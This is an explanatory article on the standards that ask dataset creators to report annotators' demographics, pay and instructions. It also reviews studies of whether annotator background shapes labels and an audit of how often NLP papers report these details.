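# Reporting annotator demographics and pay in dataset documentation

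## What do the standards ask dataset creators to report about annotators?

Many machine learning systems learn from examples that people have labelled by hand. An annotator is a person who marks a tweet as hateful or harmless, transcribes a recording or ranks two translations. Annotators include crowdworkers paid a few cents an item, contractors and linguistics professors. An annotation task is one set of annotators labelling one set of data under one set of instructions. A single paper may contain several tasks, as when researchers hire two hundred crowdworkers to label tweets, train a classifier on the results, and then ask three colleagues to grade the classifier's output. Readers would learn nothing about the colleagues from a description of the crowdworkers. When several annotators label the same items, researchers often report inter-annotator agreement, which measures how often annotators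 give the same item the same label. This measure does not show whether a different group would have agreed with the original annotators.

Chatbots also depend on annotators. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two or more of a model's answers to the same prompt and pick the best. Developers typically use these choices, called preference data, to train a second model that predicts which answer an annotator would pick. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If the annotators preferred long or cautious answers, the chatbot will tend to produce them.

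Since 2018, researchers have proposed several standard forms for documenting datasets, and some conferences now require authors to complete one. Together, these forms call for two kinds of information about annotators. The first is the demographics of the group, such as age, gender, ethnicity, first language and country, which readers need mainly to interpret the labels. The second is how the annotators were paid and treated, which matters because they are workers, whether or not their backgrounds affect the labels. A dataset creator can report one without the other, and some of the standards call for only one.

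### Data statements

In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed that every language dataset should come with a structured description. They worried that practitioners of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, collect data from one population and then build technology for another. They said this can cause two problems. A system can pick up prejudices from its training text, as when a sentiment analyser rated reviews of Mexican restaurants too low because the word "Mexican" often appeared near negative words. A system can also work worse for people unlike those in its training data, as speech recognisers do. Bender and Friedman thought neither problem could be eliminated entirely, but dataset creators can describe the people involved so that others can work out where problems are likely.

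Practice at the time fell well short of that. Authors of new datasets usually explained the annotation process with some care, but said little about the annotators beyond calling them "experts" or "crowdworkers". Two surveys of conference papers that Bender and Friedman cite found that between 33% and 81% of papers did not even name the language under study. (It always appeared to be English.)

Bender and Friedman modelled the data statement on practice in psychology and medicine, where researchers must give standard information about the people they study. A doctor considering a blood-pressure drug for a 75-year-old, for example, wants to know how old the trial's participants were. For language data, the people to describe are the speakers who produced the text and the annotators who labelled it. The full data statement has nine elements and belongs in the paper that introduces the dataset.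 Later papers that use the dataset should include a summary of 60 to 100 words and point to the full version.

Bender and Friedman include an annotator section among the nine elements on the grounds that annotators' "social address" shapes how they experience language and so how they perceive what they are labelling. Version 1 listed six characteristics: age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status, and training in linguistics or another relevant discipline.

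The form has changed twice since. McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman developed Version 2, described in *Data Statements* (2024), by running an online workshop in May 2020, where 38 practitioners from 16 countries tried the form, most of them on their own datasets, and then comparing the result with a rival form, the datasheet. Version 3 followed in McMillan-Major and Bender's *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (2024), which can also be used to plan a dataset before collecting any data.

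Version 3 keeps Version 1's names for age, gender, race or ethnicity, and socioeconomic status, but gives different advice about reporting them. McMillan-Major and Bender want creators to use categories that suit the place and community, and to give the dates of the annotation work, because the meanings of such categories change over time. For age, they want a range or a set of labels, since "all ages" is too vague. Creators should also say whether the annotators reported these facts themselves or somebody estimated them. Where no self-reports exist, the guide recommends using studies of the wider population, such as surveys of Wikipedia editors, rather than guessing gender from names.

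The language fields changed more. "Native language" became "first language(s)", which allows for people who grew up with two, and Version 3 adds proficiency in the language of the data. This addition is useful because a person's first language doesn't show how well they know another. An annotator from Manila whose first language is Tagalog may or may not read English as well as a Londoner, and readers couldn't tell which from the Version 1 fields.

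Version 3 also adds the number of different annotators. Version 1 included the number of speakers but not of annotators, which was an odd omission because ten thousand labels from three people are very different evidence from ten thousand labels from three hundred. Finally, "training in linguistics/other relevant discipline" became "relevant training", which seems broad enough to include a day's coaching on the task itself.

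In both versions, the section also covers the people who write the annotation guidelines. This is easy to overlook but probably matters a good deal, because whoever writes the guidelines for a hate-speech dataset decides whether a reclaimed slur counts as hateful. Annotators who follow the instructions will apply that decision whatever their own backgrounds.

McMillan-Major and Bender use a plain imperative for what creators must do, "should" for strong advice, and "we recommend" for one good way among others. On this scale, they strongly advise creators to describe each annotator group in prose, but they list the eight characteristics only as "suggested specifications". Creators who lack a piece of information must say so. To protect annotators' privacy, creators should also describe the dataset's annotators as a whole, never individually.

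Version 1 did not cover pay. Version 3 covers it in two places, both outside the annotator section. Under "Metadata", creators link to documentation of the annotation process, including annotator compensation. Under "Disclosure and Ethical Review", they explain how they determined the rates. Neither entry explicitly requests the amount, though the linked document may contain it. Under "Metadata", creators also provide agreement scores and link to the guidelines that annotators used.

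### Datasheets for datasets

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) based *Datasheets for Datasets* on a different model, the datasheet that comes with every electronic component and gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They proposed a similar document for datasets of every kind, made up of questions about motivation, composition, collection, labelling, use, distribution and maintenance. The model seems to have influenced the questions. Most of them treat the dataset as an object, covering what it contains, what it is good for and who will maintain it, rather than focusing on people as a description of trial participants does.

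"Datasheets for Datasets" (2018) covers annotators in one question in its section on collection. Creators state "who was involved in the data collection process", such as students, crowdworkers or contractors, and how these people were compensated, for example how much crowdworkers were paid. The data statement, proposed the same year, did not include pay.

No question in the revised text of *Datasheets for Datasets* asks for annotators' demographics. The nearest is "Does the dataset identify any subpopulations (e.g., by age, gender)?", which concerns the people the data describe. For a collection of portraits labelled by facial expression, a creator could answer it by reporting the ages of the people in the photographs, without describing the people who labelled the expressions. It would cover annotators only if the dataset recorded their characteristics alongside their labels. The questions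 in the labelling section cover what labelling took place, whether the creators kept the raw data, and whether others can get the software. The question about pay is in the section on collection, so a creator could read it as covering only the people who gathered the raw material, though the word "crowdworkers" suggests a wider meaning.

Gebru and colleagues suggest adding the data statement's questions to the datasheet of any language dataset. The datasheet covers both annotator demographics and pay only if creators add those questions. Creators are not obliged to complete a datasheet or add the questions. Gebru and colleagues call their own questions non-prescriptive, tell creators to skip those that do not apply, and recommend answering as many of the rest as possible.

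### CrowdWorkSheets

*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), by Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, most of them at Google, lists 25 questions specifically about crowdsourced annotation. The paper objects to the assumption that crowdworkers are interchangeable. People who commission annotations tend to select workers by quality scores, but labels for something like offensiveness depend on who is judging. The paper also objects to crowdworkers' working conditions, so its questions cover both who the annotators are and the conditions they work under.

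Creators must first say whether they used demographic characteristics to select annotators. They are then asked, "If you have any aggregated sociodemographic statistics about your annotator pool, please describe." The "if" lets creators who collected no statistics skip this request. Two further questions are harder to avoid. Creators must say whether they believe the annotators' characteristics affected the labels, and whether the pool included the communities that a model trained on the data might affect. The questions about instructions and pay are direct. Creators are asked "What are the precise instructions that were provided to annotators?" and "How much were annotators compensated?", with a follow-up on any pay standard they considered.

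Díaz and colleagues also explain why a bare figure for pay can mislead. Some platforms let the customer set only a price per item, so the hourly wage depends on an estimate of how long an item takes. Readers cannot work out that wage from a paper that states only "five cents per label". Workers also spend unpaid time searching for tasks. One study they cite put the median wage on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowdwork marketplace, at $3.76 an hour, or $2.83 after counting the unpaid labour.

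CrowdWorkSheets gives an imaginary example in which a team labels 20,000 tweets for toxicity. The team screens for annotators who have experienced online harassment, aims for rough gender balance, and makes sure at least a tenth are over 65. It then reports that women and people of colour make up a larger share of the annotator pool than of the platform, and that annotators who have experienced harassment may be quicker to call a tweet toxic. This is much more informative than a table of percentages because later users can see which way the labels probably lean. Completing a CrowdWorkSheet is voluntary, as with the two earlier forms.

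### The conference checklists

In 2022 reporting became part of the submission paperwork. NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* announced a form for authors submitting to that year's meeting of the North American computational linguistics association, based largely on a checklist that the machine learning conference NeurIPS had used in 2021. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system that the main computational linguistics conferences share, now includes this Responsible NLP Checklist in its submission form. Section D applies to papers that used human annotators or participants, and three of its five items bear directly on the matter here:

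- D1 concerns instructions: "Did you report the full text of instructions given to participants", including screenshots and warnings of any risks?
- D2 covers recruitment and pay together. Authors say how they recruited and paid participants, and discuss whether the payment "is adequate given the participants' demographic", with country of residence as the example. The guidance calls for the amount per task, bonuses included, and for an account of how the authors estimated the time and judged the wage fair.
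- D5 concerns demographics: "Did you report the basic demographic and geographic characteristics of the annotator population" from which the data come?

The other two items deal with consent and ethics review.

D5's question is about annotators, but its guidance calls for a data statement describing the "author population", which would ordinarily mean the people who wrote the texts. A researcher who labelled newspaper articles could therefore follow the guidance by describing the journalists, and tick "Yes" without mentioning the annotators.

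Every author who submits through ACL Rolling Review must complete the checklist, and the organisers reject without review any submission that systematically fails to give a section reference or a justification. Authors may answer "No" to D5 without penalty if they explain why, but misleading answers can lead to rejection. Authors have had more reason to answer carefully since 2025, when ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that the completed checklist of every accepted paper would be published as an appendix, first at EMNLP and then at its sister conferences.

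NeurIPS (2026) requires all main-track authors to include a paper checklist and rejects papers without one before review. Since 2021 the checklist has had an item on crowdsourcing and human subjects, under which authors state whether the paper includes the instructions participants saw and details of their pay. No item covers annotators' demographics. The NeurIPS Code of Ethics also requires researchers who use crowdsourcing or contract work to respect the minimum hourly rate in the region where the work takes place. This is stricter than US law because, as Díaz and colleagues note, US crowdworkers count as independent contractors and the federal minimum wage does not protect them.

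### Machine-readable fields

The forms described so far produce prose, which software cannot easily search or check. Croissant, a metadata format from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, describes a dataset in a structured file. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) adds twenty properties for "responsible AI" (RAI), several of them about annotation. The property `rai:annotatorDemographics` holds a "list of demographics specifications about the annotators". Others record the platform, the number of human labels per item, and the annotation protocol, which includes the type of workforce. Another covers disagreement between annotators from different social groups, in wording that closely follows CrowdWorkSheets. The specification has no property for pay.

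The demographic property is only partly machine-readable because it accepts free text with no fixed categories. A program can check whether a creator has entered something but cannot reliably compare annotators' ages across a thousand datasets. The vocabulary does not require anyone to use the property, and any reporting requirements come from conferences.

NeurIPS made a Croissant file mandatory in its dataset track in 2025. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, by the track's chairs (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026), extended the requirement to a minimal set of responsible AI (RAI) fields. That set does not include `rai:annotatorDemographics`, although what seems to be an earlier version of the rules listed it among the fields to complete "where relevant". The current NeurIPS guidelines have authors cover limitations, biases,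 sensitive information, intended uses, social impact, synthetic content, source datasets and provenance, and omitting these may be grounds for rejection.

The provenance field covers some of what the minimal set leaves out. In it, authors describe the labelling scheme, the instructions given to annotators, agreement scores where available, and the "human teams, synthetic agents and platforms" involved. Croissant 1.1, which MLCommons (2026) released in February, can also link each processing step to the people or software responsible. NeurIPS gives more detailed instructions in the help text of its *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, the online tool for completing the file. It tells authors to give the affiliations, language background and location of human teams and, for crowdsourced work, the platform, screening criteria and compensation arrangements. The list does not include age, gender or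 ethnicity. Authors are also allowed to edit the file by hand, in which case they might never see the help text.

The table sets out what each instrument requests about annotators, and what a creator must do about it in 2026.

| Instrument | Demographics | Pay | Recruitment | Instructions | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data statement, Version 1 (2018) | Yes | No | No | No | Voluntary |
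| Data statement, Version 3 (2024) | Yes | How rates were set; link to details | No | Link to guidelines | Voluntary |
| Datasheet (2018, later revised) | No | Yes | Type of worker only | No | Voluntary |
| CrowdWorkSheets (2022) | Yes, if the creator has statistics | Yes | Platform and selection | Yes | Voluntary |
| Responsible NLP Checklist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Answer compulsory; justified "No" accepted |
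| NeurIPS paper checklist | No | Yes | No | Yes | Completion compulsory |
| Croissant RAI vocabulary 1.0 | Yes | No | Platform and workforce type | Partly, under protocol | Optional in itself |
| NeurIPS 2026 dataset metadata | Language and location, in help text only | In help text only | Teams and platform; screening in help text | Yes | Minimal fields compulsory |

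## Does it matter who the annotators are?

The case for reporting annotator demographics is that people's backgrounds affect how they read a text, their readings become labels, and models learn to reproduce the labels. McMillan-Major and Bender make this argument in their guide to data statements. They also see demographic information as useful to dataset creators, who can hire annotators similar to the people who wrote the text or, if that isn't feasible, adapt the annotation guidelines to account for differences between the two groups.

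Who the annotators are plausibly matters for labels of hate speech and offensiveness. Whether a joke about immigrants is offensive depends partly on who hears it, and there is no correct answer to check the labels against. Majority voting can then erase the views of small groups. Suppose one annotator in seven belongs to some group, and three annotators picked at random vote on each comment. Members of the group will be the majority on only about one comment in eighteen, so the final labels will barely reflect their view even if they all agree.

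In parsing, which means marking the grammatical structure of sentences, an annotator's reaction to a sentence has little chance to affect the label, because guidelines usually settle whether a word is a noun or a verb. Knowledge of the language still matters, since someone unfamiliar with African American English may mislabel "finna" (roughly "about to"), but it is hard to see why the annotator's age or politics would. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Its criteria for how fully papers describe annotation include language proficiency for every task, but age, gender, nationality, country of residence and political orientation only for subjective ones.

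### Differences between demographic groups

For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) collected 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people, using samples that matched the US population by sex, age and race. In the offensiveness task, 262 annotators each rated 50 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Pei and Jurgens favoured borderline comments, where they expected background to matter most, and estimated how much ratings of the same comment differed between groups.

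Black annotators rated comments 0.29 points higher than White annotators did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did. Ratings did not differ significantly between men and women or across education levels. When other annotators rated the politeness of emails, Black annotators rated them 0.19 points higher than Asian annotators did, and people with a college degree rated them 0.15 points lower than those who had finished only high school.

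Pei and Jurgens found differences even in a reading-comprehension task, where people with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Most reading-comprehension questions have right answers, so this is a difference in performance rather than opinion. Knowing the annotators' education might help a reader estimate how many errors to expect, but checking the answers would be more reliable.

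The offensiveness results now look much less certain. Three years later, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reran the analysis in *Who and What?*, and every significant demographic difference disappeared. The original model accounted for differences in how offensive the comments were, but not in how strict the annotators were. If one Black annotator happens to be strict about everything, the original model treats that person's 50 high ratings as 50 separate pieces of evidence about Black annotators, when they are closer to one.

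When Maurer and colleagues gave each annotator a personal baseline, the estimated differences between groups hardly changed, but their standard errors grew by a factor of about 3.6. For example, the gap between Black and Asian annotators went from 0.183 to 0.187 points, with a 95% interval of about −0.13 to 0.50, which includes both no difference and a difference of half a point. A sample of 262 people is too small to determine whether the groups differ, so the reanalysis doesn't show that they agree.

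The larger standard errors also give a rough idea of how much individual annotators differ. If each annotator rates m items, and a share ρ of the leftover variation comes from some people being generally stricter than others, standard errors for demographic effects should grow by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With m = 50 and a factor of 3.6, ρ is about 0.24, so stable differences between individuals account for about a quarter of the variation that remains after allowing for the comment and the annotator's gender, race, age and education.

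Maurer and colleagues did not rerun the politeness analysis, in which each annotator also rated 50 items. If its standard errors grew by the same factor, the difference by education would remain significant, but the difference between Black and Asian annotators would not.

Pei and Jurgens drew another conclusion that seems shaky. They compared their annotators' average ratings with the scores the same comments had in an older dataset. White annotators' averages correlated with the old scores at 0.66, against about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators, and Pei and Jurgens inferred that White people had probably done most of the original labelling. But a sample that mirrors the US population contains many more White annotators than Black or Asian ones, so the White average for a comment rests on more ratings and is less noisy. It would therefore correlate better with the old scores even if the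 groups agreed perfectly.

Demographics may matter more in combination. Maurer and colleagues also analysed four datasets of harmful language, including this one, with a stricter method that shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself. However, hateful words raised older annotators' offensiveness ratings more than younger annotators'. Comparing age groups alone would not have shown that, in a hate-speech dataset, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones.

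These patterns may not carry over to new annotators. Maurer and colleagues randomly split the 4,309 annotators of a third dataset into two halves with similar demographics, and only about half of the effects appeared in both. A dataset creator who recruited annotators with the same demographics as an earlier team's annotators could still get somewhat different labels.

### Attitudes and individual differences

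Some studies find that annotators' opinions predict their labels better than demographics do. According to Maurer and colleagues, Sap and others found in 2022 that more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other annotators did, but rated posts in African American English as more toxic. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite a similar 2024 finding by Jiang and others on how social and political attitudes affect labels for sexism and misogyny.

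In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, the strongest association was between annotators' political ideology and whether they marked a post as "speculation", with a Cramér's V of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no label, the square of V is the share of variation explained, so ideology explained about 7%. The significant associations for education and area of residence were mostly between 0.07 and 0.15, or roughly 0.5% to 2% of the variation.

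Maurer and colleagues' evidence on attitudes is mixed. In the dataset they split in half, only one characteristic, how much annotators cared about protecting vulnerable people from harm, had a clear effect by itself in both halves. In a fourth dataset, the most consistent predictors of a toxicity rating were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought a platform should remove it. Both questions are very close to asking how toxic the comment is, so it isn't surprising that the answers agree.

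The text usually matters far more than the annotator's background. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analyzed whether annotators called tweets sexist and found that 92% of the variation came from differences between tweets, with the other 8% from demographics and random error. Yet the odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White annotator. If a White annotator had a 20% chance of calling a particular tweet sexist, a Black annotator's chance would be about 58%. Both findings can hold if nearly everyone labels most tweets the same way and background matters mainly for borderline ones.

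A different test is whether demographics help predict a particular person's labels. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators. Their baseline model had a separate component for each annotator. They then added components shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they repeated this with randomly assigned groups. On men's labels, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 68.0 for the baseline, 67.7 with the real gender groups and 67.6 with the random ones. None of the four attributes produced a significant improvement.

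The fallacy in their title is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Even if White annotators are more likely on average to call African American English toxic, a particular White annotator may not be. But the experiment is a hard test for demographics, because the baseline had already learned from an average of about 17 labels per person. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group averages can be useful when nothing else is known. Someone who downloads a dataset with only majority labels is in that position.

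In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with large language models on five tasks. Training made the models better at predicting labels from demographic profiles, but largely because they learned how particular annotators label. A model can do this when a profile is detailed enough to identify a single annotator, such as a 62-year-old non-binary person with a doctorate.

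Individual habits also matter in tasks with no obvious connection to identity. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. Ambiguous sentences explained only part of their disagreement, and much of the rest came from stable personal tendencies. The number of annotators therefore matters even where their demographics probably don't, because one unusually strict person can distort a small team's labels.

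### What can a reader learn from a description of annotators?

A demographic table can show that a group is missing. To learn whether including that group would have changed the labels, researchers would need to collect labels from its members for the same items. The table also covers the whole dataset, while each item usually has only a few annotators. Maurer and colleagues point out that many items may go only to members of the largest groups, even when the full set of annotators mirrors the population.

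Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data*, provide an unusually full description. They hired 14 annotators through the freelancing platform Upwork to label 15,000 Reddit comments as attacks or not. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reprint the passage in an appendix as an example of comprehensive reporting. It contains the following information:

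| Characteristic | Annotators |
|---|---|
| Nationality | 11 Indonesian, 2 Malaysian, 1 undisclosed |
| Ethnicity, in their own words | 2 Chinese, 2 Malay, 2 Gorontalo, 2 Asian; 1 each Minang, Javanese, from Flores, from Sumatra and mixed; 1 undisclosed |
| Gender | 10 women, 4 men |
| Age | 8 aged 18–29, 6 aged 30–39 |
| Language | 12 native or near-native in Indonesian; 6 intermediate or better in Malay |

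The language row is reassuring, because about 81% of the comments are in Indonesian. The nationality row is more worrying. Haber and colleagues present the dataset as centred on Singapore, but no annotator reported being Singaporean. Anyone building a moderation tool for Singapore should have a few Singaporeans check the labels, especially on the 218 comments in Singlish, the local variety of English. We can't tell from the table whether they would disagree with the existing labels.

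The ethnicity row is much less useful. "Asian" could describe all fourteen people, and the Minang come from Sumatra, so even the more specific answers overlap. Knowing that one annotator was Javanese doesn't help a reader predict anything about the labels, partly because the reader doesn't know which comments that person saw.

### Privacy

The ethnicity row is also the most revealing. Five descriptions apply to one person each, and a former client or colleague might easily recognise the annotator from Flores who did this sort of work on Upwork. Haber and colleagues also released every label with an anonymised annotator number. Annotators produced about 3,200 labels each on average, many of them on insults about religion, ethnicity or the government. The description doesn't connect ethnicities to numbers, so recognising the person from Flores wouldn't by itself reveal how they had labelled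 anything. If the dataset had listed ethnicity beside each number, anyone who recognised that person could have looked up their labels.

McMillan-Major and Bender's guide has a rule against describing annotators individually, which is meant to prevent this. They recommend giving ranges when the group of annotators or the community they come from is small. They also advise dataset creators to find out what information they can safely collect before collecting it. Haber and colleagues could have kept the age bands and replaced the list of ethnicities with "several Indonesian and Malaysian ethnic groups", and readers would have lost almost nothing.

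This protection limits research. Pei and Jurgens could look for group differences only because they knew which annotator had given each rating, and they published annotators' backgrounds with the labels so that others could check. Maurer and colleagues needed that information for their reanalysis. Outsiders cannot make such checks when dataset creators follow the Version 3 advice. A reasonable compromise may be to publish only group figures for small teams like Haber's, and to link backgrounds to labels only in large studies whose annotators have agreed to it, after merging rare categories.

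Asking annotators directly, and letting them refuse, solves part of the privacy problem. Pei and Jurgens asked their demographic questions after the offensiveness task, explained why, and offered a "prefer not to disclose" option. More than 95% of participants filled in the questionnaire. Self-reports also avoid the errors and intrusion of guessing gender or ethnicity from names.

Some questions are inappropriate even when annotators consent to answer them. An annotator who needs the work may feel unable to refuse, and a record of someone's sexuality or politics could be dangerous in some countries. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want more demographic reporting for subjective tasks, but warn that it should not pressure researchers into collecting sensitive data that is unnecessary or unsafe to hold.

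Their description of their own 12 annotators is more restrained than Haber's. They report five women and seven men, and list five countries of origin without saying how many people came from each. They give no ages or ethnicities. They give more detail about the work. The two professors spent about 10 hours in total, and the postdocs, PhD students and master's students spent about 50 hours per group, at an estimated total personnel cost of €6,300. Some of the annotators also co-wrote the paper, so their names were public anyway. The annotators were extracting facts from research papers, so readers would have learned very little from knowing their ethnicity.

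### Instructions and working conditions

Some researchers who study data work, notably Milagros Miceli, think the focus on annotators' backgrounds is misplaced. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang did several weeks of fieldwork at two companies that label images. They found that clients and managers chose the categories and annotators applied them, so the labels largely reflected the priorities of people higher up. If a client decides that every face must be one of four races, replacing the annotators won't change the categories. On this view, a table of annotators' ages and genders directs attention to the people with the least control over the dataset, and does nothing about their wages.

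The objection is strongest where instructions are strict, but even strict instructions leave a lot to the annotator's judgment. Haber and colleagues wrote extensive guidelines and told annotators to apply them rather than their own beliefs, yet all three annotators agreed on whether a comment was an attack only 49.4% of the time. Three people tossing coins would all agree 25% of the time. These figures don't suggest, however, that the disagreements followed demographic lines.

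A dataset creator can answer the objection by reporting instructions and working conditions as well as demographics. The data statement already helps a little, since its annotator section covers the people who write the guidelines. When time or space is short, Miceli's argument is a good reason to prioritize the instructions. They matter for parsing as well as hate speech, and publishing them doesn't expose any annotator. The same is usually true of a standard rate of pay. Haber and colleagues say they paid $16 an hour, well above the living wage where the annotators lived, and a reader can assess that claim without knowing anyone's ethnicity.

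## How often do published papers report who annotated and what they were paid?

Kunilovskaya and colleagues audited 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 computational linguistics papers published between 2018 and 2025. Most papers reported what kind of people did the work, such as crowdworkers or students, but they gave the annotators' ages or genders for only about 5% or 6% of tasks. They gave no information about pay for 44% of tasks.

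### How the audit worked

Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the main computational linguistics venues for 34 terms, including "manual annotation", "human evaluation" and "MTurk", and found 1,995 candidates. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each paper in full and filled in a 26-field form for every annotation task it found, covering topics such as recruitment, pay, demographics and quality control. They instructed the model to treat a demographic fact as missing unless the paper gave actual values, so "we recruited a diverse group" would not count as reporting gender.

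Extracting the data with a model cost €8,300. The team also labelled 72 tasks from 41 papers by hand, at an estimated cost of €6,300. At that rate, doing the whole audit by hand would have cost about €230,000.

The 72 hand-labelled tasks served as a check on the model. At least two people labelled each task independently and then settled their disagreements. The model matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time, while two people matched each other 79.2% of the time before settling. This comparison probably favours the model, because settled answers should contain fewer errors than one person's. The model matched individual people's answers 74.8% of the time, although its chance-corrected agreement with them was about the same as that between people.

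The model's accuracy varied a lot between fields. Its answers differed from the settled answers on only 2 of the 64 tasks compared for age, and on 2 for gender. An error rate of about 3% still matters when the rate being measured is 7% or 8%. On who the annotators were (crowdworkers, the paper's authors or some other group), its answers differed for 26 of the 64 tasks, and people often disagreed with each other about this too. None of the hand-labelled tasks reported political orientation, so the model's perfect agreement on that field doesn't show that it would detect such a report. The team also left out 20 of the 61 papers they had picked for hand-labelling, because the tasks in them were too hard to count or describe. The model may do worse on papers like those.

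### What papers report

The table compares reporting rates before and after the Responsible NLP Checklist was introduced in 2022. A reporting rate is the share of annotation tasks for which a paper states a given fact.

| What the paper says about the annotators | 2018–2021 (766 tasks) | 2022–2025 (1,901 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
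| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Nothing about compensation | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| A specific pay rate | 18.1% | 31.8% |

Reporting of age and gender has grown from almost nothing. Papers reported annotators' gender for only 8 tasks in the earlier period, compared with 157 in the later one. Changes in the reporting of country of residence and political orientation were not statistically significant. The residence figures also overstate explicit reporting, because the model counted indirect mentions, such as a statement that the annotators taught at an American university.

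Annotators' age and gender are almost irrelevant to tasks like parsing, but papers also often omit them where demographics are more likely to matter. The later period includes 423 tasks from papers on subjective or social topics such as hate speech, stance and humour. Gender was reported for only 157 tasks across all topics in that period, so at least 63% of the 423 lacked it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers on these subjective or social topics reported demographics only somewhat more often than others.

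Reporting of pay improved more, though the table slightly overstates the improvement. When a paper's own authors did the annotation, the model recorded the work as unpaid, which counted as reporting pay even if the paper never mentioned money. The share of tasks recorded as unpaid, which also include volunteers' work, rose from 9.0% to 15.3%. Excluding these tasks, the share with no information on compensation still fell from 69% to 43%.

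Papers mention pay more often than they used to, but when they do, they are hardly more likely to give a figure. Among tasks where the paper said that annotators were compensated, 64% had a figure in the earlier period and 66% in the later one. A price per item or a total sum counted as a figure, so readers may not be able to work out the hourly wage even from these papers.

The reporting rate for recruitment was far higher, at 90.4% across all eight years, but a paper could meet this standard by writing "crowdworkers" or "students", which is close to the practice that Bender and Friedman criticized in 2018. The rate for annotators' expertise was 86.5%, but this includes the tasks, about 40% of the total, that counted as reported because they required no special knowledge. Among the rest, the rate was about 78%. Papers made usable annotation guidelines available for 34.1% of tasks, gave annotators'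 language proficiency for 24.0%, and described training for 18.7%.

The reporting rate for education needs even more careful reading. It appears to have risen from 22.2% to 47.0%, but the model was instructed to mark education as reported whenever it classed the annotators as highly expert, and the share of tasks with such annotators rose from 19.2% to 37.2%. If the model always followed this instruction, only 3.0% of tasks in the earlier period and 9.8% in the later one were marked as reporting education for another reason. Some papers with expert annotators presumably did state the annotators' degrees, so the true rates lie between these figures and the published ones.

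The form had no field for race or socioeconomic status, both of which the data statement includes. Ethnicity was used only to infer language, since the model could classify annotators as native speakers if their reported ethnicity matched the language of the task. The audit therefore does not measure how often papers report race, which Pei and Jurgens linked to offensiveness ratings.

The keyword search could also have distorted the results, because researchers who mention annotation in an abstract probably take more care in describing it. To test this, Kunilovskaya and colleagues drew a random sample of 3,000 papers from the same venues and years and found annotation tasks in 1,085 of them. Where reporting rates differed significantly between the two samples, the average gap was 5.2 percentage points and the largest was 18, but neither sample's rates were consistently higher. They still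 warn that the rates they found may be too high for the field as a whole.

Researchers who don't report annotators' pay or demographics may still have collected that information and treated the annotators well. For example, a team may have paid its annotators well and not thought to mention it, or asked for their ages and kept them private.

### The completeness score

Kunilovskaya and colleagues also gave each task a completeness score, which is the number of attributes the paper reports divided by the number that apply. Ten attributes apply to every task:

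- recruitment, expertise, education, language proficiency and training
- the number of annotators and the number of items they annotated
- compensation, availability of the guidelines, and any filtering of the annotations afterwards

Five more items apply to tasks on subjective or social topics: age, gender, country of origin, country of residence and political orientation. Another six depend on the set-up. For example, a task with a single annotator doesn't lose points for lacking an agreement score.

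Leaving those six aside, suppose a parsing paper reports 8 of the 10 universal attributes and so scores 0.80. A hate-speech paper that reports the same 8, plus the annotators' country of residence, scores only 0.60 because its subject calls for 15 attributes and it reports 9.

The score is useful for tracking trends, but it gives every attribute equal weight and combines demographics with pay. A parsing paper that omits pay can still score 0.90. The score also ignores whether a paper gives the amount, so "We paid our annotators" counts as much as "$16 an hour". It penalises a hate-speech paper for omitting political orientation, even where asking about it would have put annotators at risk.

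### Did the checklist improve reporting?

Kunilovskaya and colleagues ran an interrupted time-series analysis on the scores to see whether the Responsible NLP Checklist made a difference. This method fits one trend line to the years before 2022 and another to the years after, and allows a jump between them. Scores should have jumped in 2022 if the checklist had worked at once, or started rising faster if it had worked gradually.

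Scores climbed steadily from 2018 to 2021, shifted up modestly in 2022, and then rose more slowly than before. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. They suggest that averages may hide opposite trends in different kinds of study, or that the checklist formalized habits researchers were already adopting. The checklist was based on one that NeurIPS introduced in 2021, so some authors may have changed their habits a year early.

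Another possible explanation is that, after 2022, many more papers asked people to rate the output of models, and such papers tend to describe their annotators poorly. However, scores for these tasks and for tasks that created datasets levelled off at about the same time, so this shift can't be the whole explanation.

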